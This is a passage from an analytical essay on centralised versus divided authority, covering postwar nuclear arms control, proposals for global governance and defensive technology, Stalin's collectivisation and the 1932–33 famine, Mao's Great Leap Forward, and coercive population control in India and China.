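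Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the veto would remain. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, Soviet mines and laboratories would have been open to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs, and a majority friendly to Washington would have judged any violation. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs with no reliable way to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

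When Bernard Baruch proposed international control of atomic energy in June 1946, Stalin had already ordered a bomb programme. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific that July. The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union was certain to veto it in the Security Council. Distrust between the two countries had made a central authority seem necessary, but it also prevented them from creating one, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

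Governments instead built a patchwork of nuclear institutions and treaties. They set up the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 to promote and inspect civilian nuclear power, and agreed a partial test ban in 1963. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament. President John F. Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000.

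Treaties were only part of what limited the spread of nuclear weapons. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build them, and American pressure helped stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, so part of the coordination came from one very powerful state. Treaty coverage also has large gaps. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea left it in 2003, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

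The historian Michael Bess (2022), in *Planet in Peril*, also credits the technology. Factories that make bomb material leave radioactive traces that inspectors can detect. Only states have bombs, and states fear retaliation. Even so, Bess compares relying on these weapons to rolling dice. In October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983, Soviet computers reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged the report a false alarm.

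### Skill or luck since 1945

Einstein and Russell thought that only a world government could prevent nuclear war. Eighty years later there has been neither. How much this counts against them depends on how likely war was in each of those years:

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of war in the next 100 years |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 9% | 95% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
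| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |

Someone who in 1945 thought annual risks of nuclear war of 3% and 0.1% equally likely should now be about 91% sure of the lower figure. The absence of nuclear war since then is therefore strong evidence against the view that it was almost certain within decades. But it barely distinguishes a 1% annual risk from a 0.1% one, and a 1% annual risk would still make war more likely than not over the next century.

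Some philosophers think people can infer very little about the odds of nuclear war from having survived, because nobody would be here to count a war that had killed everyone. The objection is weaker for wars that would have left survivors, as a war in 1962 probably would have.

Near-accidents provide more evidence, but people disagree about what they show. Pessimists see Petrov as the last safeguard against a war started by a faulty satellite, while optimists point out that his superiors would still have had to believe the alarm and order an attack. Counting close calls can't settle this without an estimate of how many further safeguards would have worked.

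Einstein and Russell may still be right that a divided world can't avoid nuclear war for ever. Even if they are, a world government would have to be better at avoiding one, and Einstein accepted that the government he proposed might lead to civil war.

### Bess's gradual route to global governance

Bess does not expect rival states to keep avoiding disaster. His book chapter *The International Dimension* (2022) is subtitled "Where Every Solution Stumbles" because countries that fear their rivals won't restrain themselves. He proposes changing this in stages, with practical measures now, stronger international bodies in the late twenty-first century and a mature system of global governance by about 2150. Baruch's plan, by contrast, asked countries to give up their sovereignty over atomic energy in one step.

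The early measures include arms treaties, pandemic preparation and agreements among small groups of countries to stop using fossil fuels. In the long run, Bess would enlarge the UN Security Council, abolish the veto and weight votes by population and economic power. The UN would handle only global matters such as military security, climate change and dangerous technologies. It would have collective military forces and could impose sanctions. *Planet in Peril* suggests responding to a great power that flagrantly broke international law with sanctions severe enough to make its citizens change their government. Countries would start to reduce their armies only after the system had kept the peace for decades.

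His main precedent is Western Europe, where countries that had fought for centuries formed a partial union in the four decades after 1950. He also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union, despite their rivalry, allowed each other limited inspections of their military sites in the 1980s. But the founding members of the European union were democracies under American military protection, which makes that example less encouraging than it looks. Britain was also able to leave the European Union, while a country could hardly leave a global security system without becoming a threat to it.

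The final stage would concentrate a good deal of power, though over few matters. Going slowly lets people see how each step works before they take the next, which answers Popper's objection to untested blueprints. The drawback is the time it takes. If the risk of nuclear war stayed at 1% a year, the chance of reaching 2150 without one would be about 29%. Bess replies that each partial agreement should lower the risk long before the system is complete.

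### Buterin's defensive acceleration

In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin objected to plans to save the world by "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". He proposes defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without needing a central controller. Examples include air filters, early detection of epidemics and more secure software. This is more selective than Tabarrok's proposal to speed up invention in general.

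Buterin also expects better defences to make free government easier. A community that is hard to attack has less need of a powerful protector. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes his example of Switzerland, where mountains made invasion difficult but people could still trade freely.

Buterin admits that decentralised groups are much worse at punishing harm than at rewarding good work. He once advised a scheme in which the public helped decide which projects received money, and many people hated his proposal to let participants pay to reduce a project's share. He observes that even very democratic organisations often leave decisions about punishment to a central board, and he compares decentralised punishment at its worst to mob justice.

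Nielsen likes the approach but doubts that anyone can sort technologies neatly into offensive and defensive. Countries with nuclear weapons usually describe them as defensive, and a government can harm people by withholding a vaccine. Buterin also doesn't explain who would pay. People benefit from safety they haven't bought, so companies supply too little of it. Nielsen gives the example of COVID-19 vaccines, whose makers received a tiny share of the value they created.

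### Bostrom's reply

Nielsen's most serious objection is that defensive acceleration may not be enough if Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true. If no defence against an invention is possible, he thinks the only sensible policy is to avoid learning how to make it. That would require someone to decide which research is too dangerous and stop it everywhere, which brings back the problem of central control.

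Bostrom replies to supporters of partial measures that each measure covers only some of the possible dangers. In all three historical successes, the problem itself was easier to control. CFCs came from a few companies that could sell something else, smallpox patients were easy to spot, and nuclear bombs require materials that are hard to produce. A pathogen that one person could make in a kitchen and that spread before anyone fell ill would offer none of these advantages. Treaties between governments would not stop that person, and ring vaccination would start too late.

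Supporters of divided authority can answer that some defences do not depend on knowing the danger in advance. Good air filtration would slow almost any airborne disease, including one not yet invented, and a town could install it without waiting for a world government. Filtration would not stop a pathogen that spread through food or water, and a sufficiently contagious airborne one might get past it. But the central authority that Bostrom considers could also fail, for example by mistakenly approving a disastrous experiment. His argument is strongest for weapons that individuals could make and no affordable defence could stop, and nobody knows whether such weapons are possible.

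## Forced economic transformation in the Soviet Union and Mao's China

The largest attempts to remake an economy through concentrated power began in the Soviet Union in 1928 and in China in 1958. In each country, one party led by one man tried to turn a nation of peasants into an industrial power within ten or fifteen years. No court, election or rival party could overrule either leader, and peasants soon needed official permission to move to a city. Both governments wanted industry to grow faster, so the first test of their programmes is whether it did.

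### Why Stalin collectivised the farms

In 1913, income per head in the Russian Empire was only 22% of the American level, and farming still produced more than half of national income. *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2024) reports that in 1928, 87% of Soviet workers were in agriculture but produced only 48% of GDP. Moving a tenth of the workforce from farming to industry would have raised GDP by about 34%, if those who moved became as productive as the workers already there. Another estimate puts agriculture's share of workers at 74%, which would cut the gain to about 14%. On either estimate, the country stood to gain a lot by moving people into industry.

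Those factory workers needed food, and the government wanted grain to export. The Bolsheviks had already tried taking grain by force during the civil war of 1918 to 1922. Peasants responded by planting less, and by 1921 the sown area was about 35% smaller than in 1916. About five million people died in the famine that followed. Lenin gave up the policy in 1921 and brought back a market in farm goods under the New Economic Policy (NEP). The economy recovered quickly, but peasants could again refuse to sell their grain when they disliked the price.

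Stalin used collectivisation to remove that choice. The First Five-Year Plan, published in 1928, set targets for how much grain each province would produce and how much the state would take. From late 1929 officials forced families to give up their own farms and join large collective ones. They exiled about two million people they classed as kulaks, or richer peasants, many of whom had been among the better farmers. Peasants slaughtered, ate or neglected the animals they were about to lose. Between 1929 and 1932 the number of horses fell by 42% and the number of cattle by 40%, which left the farms short of ploughing power and manure. By the summer of 1932 more than 60% of rural households lived on collective farms.

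### Was Stalin necessary for growth?

Soviet industry grew very fast. Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2012), in *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?*, report that GDP per head rose by 80% between 1928 and 1940. Output of pig iron rose 4.5-fold, electricity ninefold and machine tools twentyfold. But some of this growth was recovery from revolution and civil war, which had pushed GDP per head 63% below its 1913 level by 1921. It was still below that level in 1928.

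To estimate what would have happened without Stalin, the four economists built a model of an economy with two sectors, agriculture and everything else. Suppose one more worker would add 300 roubles of output in a factory but only 100 on a farm. Without obstacles, people would move until the difference disappeared. If it persists, something must be stopping them, such as the cost of moving or a factory owner who restricts production to keep prices high. Economists call the size of this gap a wedge. The economists calculated the wedges in the tsarist economy of 1885 to 1913 and in the Soviet economy of 1928 to 1940. They could then run the model with the wedges and productivity of a different system and compare the results.

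The published version, *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, attributes tsarist Russia's failure to industrialise mainly to monopoly power and barriers to new firms. Soviet planners greatly reduced those obstacles, but productivity suffered in both sectors. As a result, GDP per head did little better than an extension of the tsarist trend, as the comparisons summarised by Zhuravskaya and colleagues show:

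| Alternative to Stalin's policies | Result compared with what happened |
|---|---|
| Tsarist trends continue | Similar GDP per head, but higher welfare because people consume more |
| Tsarist economy without industrial monopolies | Significantly higher GDP per head |
| Japan's wedges and productivity between the wars | Substantially higher GDP per head |
| NEP continues, productivity grows 0.5% a year | Higher GDP per head at first, but level or slightly lower by the end of the 1930s; higher welfare |
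| NEP continues, productivity grows 2% a year | Much higher GDP per head |

The comparison with the New Economic Policy depends on an assumed rate of productivity growth. The lower rate is tsarist Russia's and the higher is Japan's at the time, and nobody can know which the NEP would have achieved. The comparison with a tsarist economy free of monopolies weakens the case for Stalin's policies more. If the model is right, a government that let new firms compete would have done better without seizing farms, though it would have had to be willing to confront powerful industrialists.

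A 2013 version of the study also estimated that Stalin's policies reduced people's welfare between 1928 and 1940 by the equivalent of 24% of their consumption, because the state invested so much of what they produced. It estimated a gain of 16% after 1940, and a net loss of about 1% for someone born in 1928. The later gain is a projection from the model, not a measure of what people consumed during and after the war.

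These estimates leave out the harm done by repression and famine, so even the gain after 1940 does not show that the programme's benefits outweighed its harms. However, extending the tsarist trend assumes that a government which fell in 1917 could have kept the country growing peacefully. Zhuravskaya and colleagues also report a study by Korolev, who used other countries' growth to estimate how Russia would have developed without the revolution. Korolev found steady growth through the 1920s but generally a lower level of development in the 1930s than the Soviet Union reached, perhaps partly because the Great Depression hit many of the comparison countries. Sergei Guriev co-wrote both the growth study and the survey, so the survey is not a fully independent check on the study.

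### Robert Allen's more favourable view

The economic historian Robert Allen judged Soviet industrialisation more favourably in *Farm to Factory* (2003). Both Allen and Cheremukhin's team think the main source of growth was the huge movement of labour and capital out of farming. But only the later study, by Cheremukhin's team, finds that productivity fell far behind the tsarist trend, which cancelled out the gain from moving people.

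Allen was also more optimistic about living standards than earlier scholars, who had concluded that consumption per head did not return to its 1928 level until the late 1940s or early 1950s. His view rested on estimates of how much farm produce was left for people to eat. Other historians objected to those estimates and used Soviet surveys of what households ate instead. They also found that by the late 1930s people were holding more unspent cash and paying higher prices at the markets where collective farms sold produce, both signs that goods were becoming scarcer. The evidence is mixed. Household budget surveys show some decline in calories per head between the wars, but death rates were falling outside the famine years and people were growing slightly taller.

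Even Allen does not defend collectivisation. Both studies suggest that continuing the NEP without collectivising would probably have produced better results than Stalin's policies did. Economists still disagree about whether state-led industrialisation sped up growth, but the case for seizing the farms is weak even on growth alone.

### The famine of 1932–33

The 1931 harvest was poor, and news of starvation reached Moscow, but the government did not reduce the amount of grain it took. Hungry peasants ate their seed, which made the next harvest smaller. Official figures exaggerated output in these years. Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024), in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, reconstructed the true harvests from a classified report on the Five-Year Plan that only the highest officials had seen. For Ukraine their figures are:

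| | 1930 | 1931 | 1932 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grain harvest (million tonnes) | 23.2 | 16.8 | 9.1 |
| Grain taken by the state (million tonnes) | 7.7 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Share taken | 33% | 43% | 46% |

The state took less grain in 1932 than in 1931, but a larger share of a much smaller harvest. That left rural Ukrainians about 0.5 kg of grain per person per day, when they needed about 0.78 kg. If the state had taken nothing, they would have had 1.01 kg. If they had also fed Ukraine's cities, everyone in Ukraine could have had 0.79 kg. Storage losses would have wiped out that margin, but the 0.78 kg is based on what people need for work, which is more than they need to survive. In the famine of 1921–22, people had starved in regions where they kept less than about 0.63 kg. The rest of the Soviet Union had grown enough to give everyone there 1 kg a day, so it did not need Ukrainian grain to avoid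 starvation.

In January 1933 Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to stop peasants leaving in search of food. Food aid to Ukraine in 1932 came to about 15 grams per person per day. Deaths peaked in the first months of 1933.

Estimates of the famine's death toll across the Soviet Union range from 5 million to 10.8 million, and the most cited figure is about 7 million. The estimates differ because officials failed to register many deaths, especially of infants, and historians fill the gaps in different ways. Between 2.6 and 3.9 million people died in Ukraine. In Kazakhstan, 1 to 1.5 million people died, a larger share of the population than in any other republic.

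### Why so many of the dead were Ukrainian

Historians have long disputed whether Soviet policy singled out Ukrainians during the famine. Davies and Wheatcroft, who wrote the standard economic history of the famine, thought Ukraine suffered most because it was a major grain region with bad weather. Nobody has found an order from Stalin to starve Ukrainians. Other historians, including Robert Conquest and Anne Applebaum, regard the famine as deliberate terror.

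There are no records of deaths by ethnic group, so Markevich and colleagues compared provinces. Among those with similar grain production and a similar share of people in cities, provinces with more ethnic Ukrainians had higher death rates in 1933. The size of the harvest made no clear difference among provinces with the same share of Ukrainians. They calculate that if ethnic Ukrainians had died at the same rate as others, there would have been 92% fewer famine deaths in Ukraine and 77% fewer in Ukraine, Russia and Belarus combined.

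Comparisons between places can mislead, because the people who died in a largely Ukrainian district may not have been Ukrainian. But the pattern is hard to explain in any other way. It also holds between districts of the same province, and among Ukrainians living in Russia. The sharp drop in death rates at the border between Ukraine and Russia disappears once the researchers account for how many Ukrainians lived on each side. In the famine of 1892, under the tsars, places with more Ukrainians did not suffer more.

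They also estimated that in 1932 an entirely Ukrainian province would have lost a share of its harvest 18 percentage points larger than one with no Ukrainians. Differences in how much grain people could keep account for roughly half of the extra Ukrainian deaths. Border closures, smaller shipments of aid and the seizure of other foods may explain some of the rest. These percentages deserve some caution, since the model implies only about 1.5 million excess deaths in Ukraine, well below the demographers' estimates, probably because many deaths went unregistered.

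This is strong evidence against the view that bad weather and uniform quotas explain the Ukrainian deaths. *Stalin's Famine*, an article on the research blog Broadstreet, adds that weather does not predict where harvests fell within Ukraine, and that districts with more collective farms had higher death rates than otherwise similar ones. The evidence does not settle what Stalin wanted. The government may have taken more from Ukrainians because it feared their nationalism, because they had resisted collectivisation more fiercely, or both.

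The famine was the largest of the many harms caused by Stalin's rule. From 1922 to 1952, the authorities also executed about 1 million people for political reasons, nearly 1.6 million people died in labour camps, and another famine, in 1946, killed more than a million. The authorities deported at least 5.8 million people.

### The defence from the war with Germany

Stalin's defenders can reply that the Soviet Union would have lost to Germany without the factories he built. In February 1931 Stalin told industrial managers that the country was fifty to a hundred years behind its rivals and had ten years to catch up or be crushed. Germany invaded in June 1941. German planners expected some 30 million people to starve in the conquered territory, so a policy that prevented defeat could have saved far more people than the famine killed.

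The growth-model study does not fully answer this, because tanks need steel and machine tools, and two economies with the same GDP can produce very different amounts of them. A government accountable to consumers would probably have built fewer steelworks in the 1930s. Stalin's power to hold down consumption may therefore have helped the Red Army even if it did nothing for growth.

But the defence has to justify collectivisation, which caused most of the deaths, as well as the factories. Collectivisation made it easier for the state to seize the grain it needed, but it also destroyed much of what the country needed to grow that grain. After the famine, the government sent more tractors to the countryside, apparently to make up for the people who had died. The factories that made those tractors could have been producing for the army. If Allen and Cheremukhin's team are right that the NEP without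 collectivisation would have left the country richer, Stalin could have built the same steelworks with less harm.

Suppose that a German victory would have led to 30 million more deaths and that collectivisation caused 7 million. Collectivisation would then have saved more lives than it took only if it reduced the chance of defeat by more than 23 percentage points, compared with an industrial programme that left peasants their farms. Nobody has shown an effect close to that size.

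Stalin's unchecked power also weakened the army it was supposed to equip. The purges of 1937 and 1938 killed three of the five marshals and removed thousands of other officers. In the spring of 1941 Stalin dismissed repeated warnings of a German attack, and the Soviet Union lost much of its industrial west within months of the invasion. It won the war, but about 26.5 million of its people died. The threat from Germany can't have been the original reason for the first Five-Year Plan, because Hitler's party won less than 3% of the vote in 1928, the year the plan began.

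### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to make China an industrial power by mobilising its huge rural workforce. He wanted to overtake British industry within fifteen years. The Communist Party merged farms into communes of several thousand households and replaced family kitchens with canteens. It sent millions of farmers to dig canals or smelt iron in small furnaces, some of them while crops still needed harvesting.

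China's steel output rose from about 5 million tonnes in 1957 to nearly 19 million in 1960, then fell below 7 million in 1962. Much of the metal from the small furnaces was useless. The Great Leap Forward failed by its own standard within four years, and it cannot be defended, as Stalin's industrialisation can, as preparation for the war with Germany or anything comparable. Cheremukhin's team, which studied a longer period, found that Mao's policies after 1957 damaged farm productivity even more than Stalin's had after 1928. Manufacturing productivity grew faster in China, and the two programmes had similar effects on GDP per head.

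Famine began in the winter of 1959–60 and lasted until 1961. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) gives a range of 16.5 to 45 million deaths. The low estimates rely on official death registers, which local officials kept badly or falsified. Demographers who correct for unregistered deaths get about 30 million. The historian Frank Dikötter put the number at 45 million or more after finding higher counts in party archives than in published local histories. Estimates also vary with the death rate that scholars treat as normal. China had about 650 million people, so changing that rate by one death per thousand people a year changes the three-year total by about 2 million.

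### How the most productive places starved

Meng and colleagues found that during China's famine, death rates were higher in places that had produced more food per person, whereas in an ordinary famine people die where food is scarcest. This pattern did not exist in normal years. They also found that the countryside as a whole had kept enough grain that sharing it evenly would have prevented a severe famine.

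Their explanation is the way the state collected grain. Officials set quotas from the harvest they expected, based on past output, and took a larger share from more productive places. They could not adjust the quotas when the actual harvest turned out smaller. An example with two counties of equal population shows how this can kill people. Suppose everyone needs 200 kg of grain a year to survive. The poorer county normally grows 300 kg per person and the richer one 500 kg, and the state wants to leave 290 kg in each. It therefore sets quotas of 10 kg and 210 kg. Then both harvests fall by a fifth:

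| Kilograms per person | Poorer county | Richer county |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected harvest | 300 | 500 |
| Quota | 10 | 210 |
| Actual harvest | 240 | 400 |
| Left to eat under the fixed quota | 230 | 190 |
| Left to eat if the quotas were 30 and 190 | 210 | 210 |

People in the richer county starve although the average across both counties is 210 kg, enough for everyone to live. When harvests fall by a fifth, the richer county loses 100 kg per person and the poorer one only 60 kg, and a fixed quota leaves the farmers to bear the whole loss. The last row shows that the state could have collected the same total without causing any deaths if it had known the size of the harvests and changed the quotas in time.

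The famine was a lethal case of Hayek's problem of local knowledge. Farmers knew that the harvest had failed, but the officials who set the quotas were far away in Beijing. Exaggerated harvest reports made the shortage worse. If officials in the richer county claimed a harvest of 600 kg when the real one was 400 kg, and the state again tried to leave residents 290 kg, it would take 310 kg and leave them 90 kg.

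### Officials' careers

Local leaders had reasons to send such reports. The party had purged hundreds of thousands of people as "rightists" in 1957, and those who kept their posts could prove their loyalty by announcing record harvests. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) argued that the hope of promotion mattered too. It compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with those run by alternate members, who ranked just below them.

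In *Displays of Loyalty…*, Farley (2011) summarizes the reasoning. The next step above full membership was the Politburo, a group of about 20, most of whom had fought in the revolution from early on. Outsiders had almost no chance of joining it, so full members had little to gain by impressing Mao, while alternate members could still hope to become full ones. Kung and Chen reported that provinces under alternate members handed over about 3% more of their grain and had about 1.1 more excess deaths per thousand people.

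Those numbers are now in serious doubt. In 2023, the American Political Science Review issued an expression of concern about *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, which it had published. Its editors warned that errors in the calculations may make the core findings unreliable, and the original data are no longer available.

Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, had already retested the idea by comparing officials ranked close to the line between full and alternate members, who should have been alike in most other ways. The gap in grain procurement between these officials was three times as large as the gap between all full and all alternate members. This supports the claim that ambition affected how much grain officials took. But China had fewer than thirty provinces, so very few leaders can have been close to the line, and Kung was re-examining his own theory. Career incentives probably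 made the famine worse, but nobody has a trustworthy estimate of how much.

### The goal, the information and the lack of a brake

Some of the harm followed from the goal of rapid industrialisation. Any government that wants to build steelworks quickly has to hold down consumption, and the estimated 24% loss of consumption in the Soviet Union mostly reflects this. But Japan industrialised without a comparable famine, so the wish to move people from farms to factories can't account for the millions of deaths. Stalin also aimed to break the peasants' resistance, and this led to deaths. The extra grain he took from Ukrainians and the closed borders are hard to explain as mistakes. Markevich and colleagues note that in China, by contrast, deaths did not follow ethnic lines, and party leaders' own political bases suffered badly.

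Bad information did more damage in China. In 1958 and early 1959 Mao and the planners received wildly inflated harvest reports, and even a well-meaning ruler relying on them would have set quotas too high. Soviet leaders had better information, since news of hunger had reached them after the 1931 harvest. In August 1932 Stalin wrote to his deputy Lazar Kaganovich that party committees in about fifty Ukrainian districts had spoken out against the grain quotas. He reduced the targets, but he treated the protests as disloyalty and sent Kaganovich and Vyacheslav Molotov to collect what remained. That December the Politburo, the party's top body, ordered local authorities to crush resistance and meet the quotas.

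Mao also received a warning in July 1959, when the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap in a private letter to him. Mao dismissed Peng and began another purge of "rightists", which gave officials even more reason to hide bad news. China exported about 4 million tonnes of grain that year, enough to keep roughly 20 million people alive for a year.

In both countries, most of the deaths came after the leader had heard that something was badly wrong. Ignorance can't excuse those deaths, and better statistics alone would not have prevented them. The people who wanted to change course had no vote, court or newspaper they could use to force the leader to listen, and what happened to Peng showed others the danger of trying.

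A dictatorship could still reverse a policy if its leader chose to. Lenin gave up grain seizures in 1921, when famine and revolt threatened Bolshevik rule. China's leaders began to retreat from the Leap in late 1960, and in 1961 they imported grain and let peasants farm small private plots again. With Mao's consent, which they needed, they could have taken those steps at any time in the previous two years.

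## Coercive population control in India and China

India and China limited births partly because experts had forecast a global catastrophe. Their campaigns are therefore a closer match for Bostrom's argument about dangerous technology than the seizure of farms under Stalin and Mao, who wanted to make their countries powerful quickly.

### The forecasts

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the American biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would die in the 1970s. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* quotes his view that the Indian government should have sterilised every man with three or more children, and that the United States should have supplied helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments. He called this "coercion in a good cause".

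Hardin's essay on the commons came out the same year and was mainly about population. He thought parents were in the same position as his herdsmen sharing a pasture, and that people should therefore give up the freedom to have as many children as they like. In Bostrom's terms, overpopulation would be a Type-2b danger, in which many people each do a little damage.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), written for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people, added a computer model of population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources. Marketplace (2010) summarises its warning that the world would reach its limits within a century if consumption and population kept growing at the same rates. It was easy to forget that the warning depended on this condition.

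India announced the world's first government programme to limit population growth in 1951, long before these books appeared. Later that decade, a study for the World Bank persuaded Indian officials that high fertility was keeping the country poor. *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, an article based on the archive of an official inquiry, argues that the campaign of the 1970s was meant as a technical solution to poverty. Foreign alarm about population growth added pressure. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes President Lyndon Johnson's promise in January 1966 to help countries that balanced their population against their food supply.

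### A missile scientist's projections

In China the forecasts had a more direct effect. Mao's government had wrecked demography as a discipline, but defence scientists had kept working, according to *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (UC Irvine School of Social Sciences, 2010), a summary of a book by the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh. One of these scientists was Song Jian, who worked on missiles and specialised in the mathematics of controlling machines. Greenhalgh's *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) traces how Song adapted the Club of Rome's work between 1978 and 1980 and persuaded China's leaders that limiting nearly every couple to one child was the only solution.

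Song had come across the Western literature at a 1978 congress in Helsinki. According to Law & Liberty, he seems not to have realised that many Western scientists disputed it. The Seneca Effect blog post *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* disputes Greenhalgh's account of how closely the congress was tied to the Club of Rome.

Song and a colleague calculated that if Chinese women kept having three children each, the population would pass 3 billion by 2050. The arithmetic was reasonable, but fertility had just fallen from nearly six children per woman to fewer than three in a decade, so there was little reason to expect it to level off at three. Song's group also claimed that China's ideal population a century later was 700 million or less, although nobody had a reliable way to calculate such an ideal. Reaching that number would require women to have close to one child each.

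Song's projections may have justified the decision more than they caused it. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) points out that the leadership was already considering a one-child limit in 1978 because it wanted income per head to grow faster. If the leaders already wanted the limit, the projections gave them a scientific reason for it, and they had little incentive to look for mistakes.

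### India's sterilisation campaign

In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government declared a state of emergency, which lasted 21 months. The government jailed opponents and censored the press. Gandhi's son Sanjay held no government post but pushed state leaders to sterilise more people. In April 1976 the government announced that states could make sterilisation compulsory if they thought it necessary.

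The central government gave each state a target, as it had since the 1960s. India's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025) gives the results, taken from the Shah Commission, the inquiry that the next government set up. In the year to March 1976, the states carried out 2.6 million sterilisations against a target of 2.5 million. The following year they carried out 8.1 million against a target of 4.3 million, though the pattern varied widely:

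| 1976–77 | Target | Sterilisations | Sterilisations as a multiple of the target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Delhi | 29,000 | 138,517 | 4.8 |
| Haryana | 52,000 | 222,000 | 4.3 |
| Madhya Pradesh | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 3.7 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 400,000 | 837,000 | 2.1 |
| Tamil Nadu | 500,000 | 569,756 | 1.1 |
| Kerala | 222,500 | 206,600 | 0.9 |

Most Indian states went far beyond what the central government had asked for, because their officials' careers depended on the number of sterilizations. *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (Pelras and Renk, 2022) describes weekly targets for public employees, including teachers and, in some states, police officers and tax collectors. Those who fell short could lose their pay or their jobs. Ambitious officials could impress their superiors by finding more people to sterilize, whereas officials in China's Great Leap Forward had reported grain that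 did not exist.

Many public employees had to be sterilised to keep their benefits. According to an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, people needed a sterilisation certificate to draw a salary or renew a rickshaw licence, and police picked up poor people at railway stations and bus stops. Surgeons carried out 1.7 million operations in September 1976 alone, more than half the previous year's total. Demand for a permanent operation can't have grown so fast without pressure.

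The rules excluded unmarried people, those over 55 and those with fewer than two children. The Shah Commission still received 110,701 reports of officials forcing ineligible people to be sterilised, including 548 about unmarried people. The ministry gives 1,774 deaths linked to the operations, while Pelras and Renk count 1,690 reports of deaths in the commission's findings. The higher figure is about one death for every 6,000 operations over the two years, but it includes only deaths reported to the inquiry.

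The campaign reached roughly 8% of couples in which the woman was of childbearing age. It probably reduced births by less than that figure suggests, because sterilising a man of 60 or a couple who already wanted no more children prevents few births. India's birth rate was already falling. Gulhati (1977), in the World Bank working paper *India's Population Policy*, put it at about 45 per 1,000 people in the 1950s and 40 to 42 in the 1960s, and attributed the fall to later marriage, better health and schooling, and voluntary family planning.

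### The reaction of voters and parents

Indira Gandhi stopped the campaign when she called an election in January 1977, and her Congress party lost in March. Pelras and Renk found that states with more coercion were more likely to vote Congress out. Voters had other reasons to be angry, such as the mass arrests, so nobody can say how many votes the party lost because of sterilisation. The new government rejected compulsion in April, and the number of sterilisations fell below a million the following year.

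The election ended the coercion, but people still distrusted clinics. To measure the damage, Pelras and Renk scored each state by how far it had exceeded its sterilisation target in 1976–77. A state that just met its target scores 0, and one that doubled it scores 1. They then used a 1982 survey of rural households to compare children born after April 1976 with their older siblings.

Each extra point on the scale was associated with a drop of about 14 percentage points in the share of the younger children who had received any vaccine. Among older children, that share was 84%. Coverage of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough fell by about 7 percentage points from a base below 20%, but that result could more easily be due to chance. Hospital births seem to have declined too.

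A weakness of the comparison is that the younger children had had less time to get vaccinated. Pelras and Renk allow for year of birth, but their result could still be misleading if parents in the high-coercion states usually had their children vaccinated later. They could not check this, and they had only 16 states to compare. Some of their other findings do point to distrust. The drop was larger near rural hospitals, where people were more likely to have seen the campaign at work, and better-educated parents in high-coercion states were less likely to vaccinate their children than similar parents elsewhere. Greenough's warning that force in the smallpox campaign could damage later vaccination programmes therefore looks justified.

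### China's birth limits

Chinese officials were already forcing people to have fewer children before 1980. Under a campaign called "later, longer, fewer", which began in the early 1970s while Mao was still in power, couples had to marry late, wait at least four years between births and stop at two children in cities or three in the countryside. Whyte and colleagues describe local officials who tracked women's menstrual cycles to detect unauthorised pregnancies and threatened to deny extra children the registration they needed for rations and schooling. Fertility fell from nearly six children per woman around 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade, one of the fastest declines ever.

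From 1980 the Chinese government tried to limit most couples to one child. The worst year was 1983, when medical staff carried out 20.7 million sterilisations, 14.4 million abortions and 17.8 million insertions of contraceptive coils. The number of sterilisations was more than twice that in India's worst year. Fertility barely fell in the 1980s, partly because the government had also let people marry younger.

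Rural resistance forced a compromise in the mid-1980s that let most rural couples have a second child if their first was a girl. In 1991 the party made local officials personally responsible for the birth targets, and those who missed them could lose their posts even if the local economy was booming. *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (Goodkind, 2017) reports that fines rose to two or three times an average annual salary in many provinces, and that parents typically paid them off over 7 or 14 years. The film director Zhang Yimou paid more than $1.2 million for two unauthorised births. Other parents hid or abandoned their children, usually daughters, and foreigners later adopted 120,000 children from state orphanages.

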